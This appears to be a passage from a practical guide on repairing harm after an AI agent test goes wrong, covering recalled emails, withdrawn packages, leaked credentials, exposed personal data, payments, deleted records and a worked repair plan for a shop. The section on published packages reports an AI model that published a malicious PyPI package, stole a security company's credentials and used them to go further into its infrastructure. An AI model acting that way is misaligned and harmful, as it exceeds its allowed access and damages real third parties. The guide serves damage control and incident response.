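For the shop, only the GDPR is likely to matter. Suppose request 17 goes wrong during the live test, and the testers notice the misdirected email at 10:30 on a Tuesday. If the shop has to report the breach, it has until 10:30 on Friday. One address sent to one stranger may pose so little risk that the shop only needs to record the breach internally. But if the customer has moved to get away from a violent partner and the email went to someone who knows him, the risk is high and the shop has to warn her as well as report the breach. The testers can't tell from the logs which case applies, so they should call her that morning.

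## What can still be repaired, by kind of damage

Once the testers have stopped the run and warned the people affected, they can start on repairs. These usually depend on someone else, such as a mail provider, a package registry, a bank or a stranger who received a message. Some options expire within seconds and others within days, so the testers should start with the one that expires first.

### Sent messages

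Gmail offers an "Undo" button for five seconds after sending, which users can extend to 30, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. Users cannot recall the message after that, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, so a tester who notices a wrong email ten minutes later is too late.

Microsoft's hosted mail service, Exchange Online, can delete a recalled message from the recipient's mailbox on the server, even if the recipient has already read it. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports that this succeeds more than 90% of the time within one organisation. By default, recall works on messages up to 365 days old, and administrators can set any limit from five minutes to ten years, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online*. Copies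 that the recipient forwarded by hand are not removed. If the recipient's mailbox is under a legal hold, the recalled message also remains available to investigators.

Message recall in Exchange Online used to work only within the sender's organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that it would extend to other organisations that use Microsoft 365, with a rollout from mid-August. Cross-tenant recall is off by default, so the receiving organisation has to switch it on and add the sender's organisation to a list. A shop could ask its regular suppliers to do this before a test, but that won't help with customers who use personal accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) concludes that the sender can do nothing about a message sent to Gmail or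 Proton.

The remaining option is to write to the recipient. *Common data protection mistakes and how to fix them*, from the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, advises trying to recall the email immediately and, if that doesn't work, asking the recipient to delete it. Writing to the recipient can work even after they have read the email. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Agency averts harm by recalling email* describes a New Zealand case in which the recipient had already opened the message and a staff member's follow-up resolved the problem.

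For the refund test, a correction might read:

> **Correction to our 10:20 email about a refund**
>
> At 10:20 today we emailed you about a $40 refund. We sent that email by mistake while testing our software, and you have no refund due. Your order hasn't changed. The email also contained another customer's details. Please delete it from your inbox and deleted items, don't pass it on, and reply to tell me when you've done so. I'm sorry for the mistake.
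>
> Marta Ruiz, customer support, 555-0142

The correction gives the original email's subject line and time so the customer can find it. It says what was wrong, what is true and what the customer should do, without repeating the other customer's details. It has no links or attachments, because an unexpected email about money already looks like a scam. A person should write it and send it separately to each recipient. If the customer replied to the original or forwarded it, their Sent folder contains another copy. The University of Sussex has staff ask outside recipients to clear that folder, among other places.

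### Published code and packages

Programmers share reusable code as packages through public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If an agent publishes a bad package, the testers can ask for several kinds of removal, and the names are easy to confuse:

| Action | Who can take it | Effect on new installations | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw ("yank") a release on PyPI | The project's owner | Installers skip the release unless someone requests that exact version | Yes |
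| Deprecate a package on npm | The owner | Installation still works but shows a warning | Yes |
| Quarantine a project on PyPI | PyPI | Ordinary installation fails for every release | Yes, by an administrator |
| Delete a project on PyPI | The owner or an administrator | Ordinary installation fails | No |
| Unpublish a package on npm | The owner, if the package meets npm's conditions | Ordinary installation fails | No |

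Withdrawal is meant for releases that are broken or insecure, according to PyPI's *Yanking*. It is too weak for malicious code, because many programs request an exact version and would still get it. Quarantine blocks exact-version requests too. It also stops the owner from changing the project, which matters when the owner is an account that the agent created. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects since August of that year, released one, and removed the others.

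Deleting a project from PyPI makes its name available to any other user, according to PyPI's deletion warning, quoted in the forum thread *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one*. A program that still installs the package by that name could then get a stranger's code. Testers should report the package to PyPI for quarantine instead of deleting the project immediately. If they control the agent's account, they should also withdraw the release while they wait.

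npm lets owners unpublish a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Otherwise the owner can only deprecate it.

Deleting a package from npm, even promptly, doesn't delete the copies on other registries. According to npm's post *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* (last updated in 2020), several thousand other registries mirror npm's, and each new public package reaches them within two or three seconds. npm notifies the mirrors when it deletes something but can't make them delete it too.

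Removing a malicious package from a registry also doesn't help machines that have already installed it. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a hacking exercise. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's malware scanner. The package's hidden code sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

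To repair this, the owner of each of the 15 systems has to remove the package, find out what its code did, and replace every credential the code could have read. The testers have to identify the owners. PyPI's public download statistics don't name them, so the best evidence may be the data that arrived at the agent's collection point.

A popular package spreads far more widely in the same time. In 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models. PyPI's report on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before quarantine, or about 780 a minute. PyPI took 1 hour and 12 minutes of that time to act on the first report of the malware. PyPI recommends that developers set their installers to ignore releases less than three days old, which would have protected them here.

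Code on GitHub has the same problem with copies. An owner can rewrite a project's history to remove a file, but according to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the file may survive in other people's copies, GitHub's cached pages, and any code submission that refers to it. GitHub's support staff will clear the last two, but only if the data is sensitive and replacing a credential wouldn't remove the risk. They can't clear copies on colleagues' computers, and a colleague who updates an old copy and uploads it will put the file back. Rewriting the history can also draw attention to the file, because anyone with an old copy of the project can compare it with the new history and see what is missing.

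### Leaked credentials

A leaked credential is easier to deal with than other leaked information because its owner can disable it. GitHub advises revoking or replacing the credential first, and notes that cleaning up the repository's history may then be unnecessary. If the owner only deletes the text, anyone who copied the credential can still use it.

Many owners leave leaked credentials active for years. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, found that 64% of the working credentials it had detected in public code in 2022 still worked four years later. It attributes this to teams' fear of breaking their own live services, so listing which programs use each credential before the test will save time afterwards.

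Amazon's cloud service, AWS, shows what a proper replacement involves. When AWS finds a customer's key in public, it blocks some of the key's more dangerous uses and alerts the customer, but it leaves the key partly working so as not to interrupt the customer's business. The owner has to finish the job. Kruse, in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, an old post to which AWS still refers customers, gives these steps:

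1. Find out what the key can do. If it can change sensitive data, disable it immediately. If it can only read data that is public anyway, there is time to create a new key and switch programs over first.
2. Disable the old key instead of deleting it, so that it can be restored if something important stops working.
3. Cancel any temporary credentials made with it. They can last up to 36 hours, and replacing the key doesn't affect them. The owner can add a rule that refuses every temporary credential issued before a chosen time.
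4. Give the programs that need access a new credential, preferably a short-lived one.
5. Check the logs for what anyone did with the key, and look for new accounts or other ways back in.

The log review should start from the moment of exposure, which may be days before anyone noticed. GitHub's *Investigation areas* recommends the platform's audit log for tracing the use of a leaked token. If the agent exposed someone else's credential, only that person or company can replace it and read the logs, so the testers have to include the time the exposure began in their warning. Replacing the credential doesn't recover anything an intruder copied while it worked.

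### Disclosed personal data

When an agent exposes personal information, the testers can close off access by taking down the file, disabling the shared link or asking a search engine to drop its saved copy. Anyone who has already read the information will still know it, and people can't replace a home address or medical history as they would a password.

The remaining risk depends heavily on who received the information. ICO's *Personal data breach examples* describes sensitive information emailed to the wrong colleague. The colleague worked under the same data security rules as the sender, deleted the email and told the sender, and the regulator considered harm very unlikely. The regulator adds that the risk would have been higher if the email had gone to a member of the public. A stranger's confirmation that they have deleted an email is useful, but the testers can't check it.

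ICO's *72 hours how to respond to a personal data breach* advises recovering the data immediately if possible and protecting the people most affected. To protect them, the testers need to consider what someone could do with each piece of data. The bank can replace a card number, and the customer can change a phone number. If an address reaches someone dangerous, the customer may need to stay somewhere else. She can judge that danger much better than the shop can, so the shop should start by asking her what help she needs.

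### Payments

The shop can refund a mistaken charge itself, but if the agent sends money to someone, the shop soon needs that person's cooperation to get it back.

| Mistake | How long the repair stays open | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Charge to a customer's card | No short limit | Nobody's |
| Refund to a card | A short, unspecified period for cancelling it | Nobody's during that period, then the customer's |
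| Refund by bank transfer that is waiting for the customer's bank details | Until the customer supplies them, up to 45 days | Nobody's |
| Completed euro bank transfer | Ten bank working days from settlement for a standard recall | The recipient's |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Closed once the network confirms it | The recipient's |

The card rows follow Stripe's rules. A person can cancel some card refunds in the Stripe Dashboard, but software can't. A refund made soon after the original charge may go through as a reversal, which removes the charge from the customer's statement, and nobody can cancel a reversal. A mistaken charge can be refunded, but Stripe keeps its fee for the original payment, and the customer may wait five to ten business days for the money.

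If the mistaken charge was a direct debit from a bank account, the shop should check for a dispute before refunding it. A customer who has already disputed the charge with the bank could otherwise receive the money twice.

The arrangement in the third row is unusually forgiving. For some bank transfers, Stripe has to email the customer for account details before it can pay a refund. Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* shows that the shop can cancel the refund while Stripe waits for those details.

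For completed transfers in euros, the sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money. SAP, whose software many banks use, says the ten-day limit applies to duplicates, technical errors and fraud. It also says the recipient's bank will return nothing if its customer disagrees. Bob's second $500 would count as a duplicate if it had been a euro transfer. A correctly executed payment to the wrong person is not one of these three reasons, though Oracle's *Payments Recall* also lists a customer's request as an accepted reason. The time limit can depend on the reason and the version of the rules, so the shop should call its bank the same day. It should also get the details right, because a bank can recall each payment only once under the 2025 rules, according to Mambu's *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates*.

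French banks have a separate procedure for reversing transfers in bulk, but CFONB, their standards body, limits it to the banks' own technical errors, so a shop whose agent paid the wrong people can't use it.

A cryptocurrency transfer doesn't go through a bank that could be asked to reverse it. The issuers of some coins can freeze them in the recipient's account, but freezing them doesn't return them to the sender. An agent under test should have no access to a wallet that holds anything of value.

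### Deleted data without a backup

When nobody made a backup, the testers should first stop using the disk. Deleting a file often removes only the reference to it, and its contents survive until something overwrites them. Recovery software can sometimes find them, and the testers should run it on a copy of the disk. It often fails on modern solid-state drives, which may clear deleted space within minutes. The testers should next ask the hosting company, which may have copies that it doesn't advertise, as PocketOS found.

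After that, recovery means rebuilding the data from other records of it. Vanlightly recommends systems that log each operation before carrying it out, because a person may be able to use the log to repair the damage manually even when the log can't reverse it.

If the agent deleted 40 orders from the live shop, staff can start with the payment company's records and the confirmation emails, as in the restore drill. The courier knows which parcels arrived, and an accountant may have last month's export. The agent's tool log is also a good source, because it contains every order the agent looked up, exactly as the database returned it. The agent's summary of those orders is much less reliable.

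The testers should load the rebuilt orders into a separate table and compare it with an outside total before anyone uses it. If the payment company's records show 40 payments worth $1,912 and the table has 39 orders worth $1,872, one $40 order is missing. Notes that existed only in the database, such as "leave with the neighbour", cannot be recovered. The testers should also label each rebuilt order with its source, so that staff know to check it if a customer disagrees.

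Overwritten records are harder to spot, because nothing appears to be missing. CJ Combs, a consultant interviewed by IT Brew, worked on an agent that reads a cleaning company's job forms and decides whether to update an old record or add a new one. A wrong choice could replace a good record and affect what people are paid. If the company keeps the original forms, it can reconstruct the right record from them. Combs added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary store, where an employee can undo a mistake.

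### A repair plan for three emails and one refund

Suppose the shop's sandbox test goes wrong in two ways. The testers left real customers' details in the copied database, and when the mail catcher crashed after 37 messages, the software sent the last three, for requests 38, 39 and 40, through the live mail provider. A forgotten live key also made one of the 40 refunds real.

None of these customers had asked for a refund. All three emails promised $40, and the one to customer 40 also contained customer 17's name and address. The testers noticed at 10:30, stopped the run and disconnected the mail provider. Staff time costs the shop $30 an hour.

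| Repair | Owner | Deadline | Cost | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to cancel the live refund in the Dashboard | Bookkeeper | 10:35 | 10 minutes, plus $40 if it is too late | None for the customer, once she knows why the money came |
| Disable and replace the live key, then check every request made with it | Developer | 10:45 | 60 minutes | None, if the log shows only the one refund |
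| Phone customer 17 about the disclosed address | Privacy lead | 11:00 | 30 minutes, plus any help she needs | A stranger knows where she lives |
| Send customer 40 a correction and ask for the email's deletion | Privacy lead | 11:15, with a phone call at 16:00 if there is no reply | 20 minutes | Customer 40 may remember the address or keep a copy |
| Send corrections to customers 38 and 39 | Support manager | 11:30 | 20 minutes | They may trust the shop's emails less |

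The staff time comes to 140 minutes, or $70. If the refund has already gone through, the total is $110.

The bookkeeper could ask the customer to return the $40, but that probably isn't worth the time. If getting the money back takes an hour of work, which costs the shop $30, and succeeds half the time, the shop recovers an average of $20. For a $4,000 refund, the same hour would recover an average of $2,000. The shop shouldn't charge the customer's card again in either case, because she hasn't agreed to a new payment.

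Some losses are beyond all of these repairs. Suppose customer 39 saw that $40 was on its way, paid a bill before reading the correction, and went overdrawn, and her bank charged her $35. The correction was accurate and reasonably quick, but it doesn't return the fee, and the shop can't make her bank waive it. Paying her $35 is the only remedy left. Compensation is also the only remedy whenever a person has already lost something that neither the shop, the service involved nor the recipient can restore.

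If Customer 17 feels unsafe, the shop can pay for new locks or a few nights in a hotel. That reduces the danger but doesn't make her address secret again, and no payment will be adequate if someone hurts her. Where the GDPR applies, she may also have a legal claim, since Article 82 covers distress as well as financial loss, provided she can show she suffered it.

The plan should name someone who can approve payments up to a set amount, say $500 per person, without waiting for a meeting. Before the test, that person should ask the shop's insurer whether the policy covers such payments, because some insurers refuse to reimburse payments they didn't approve first.
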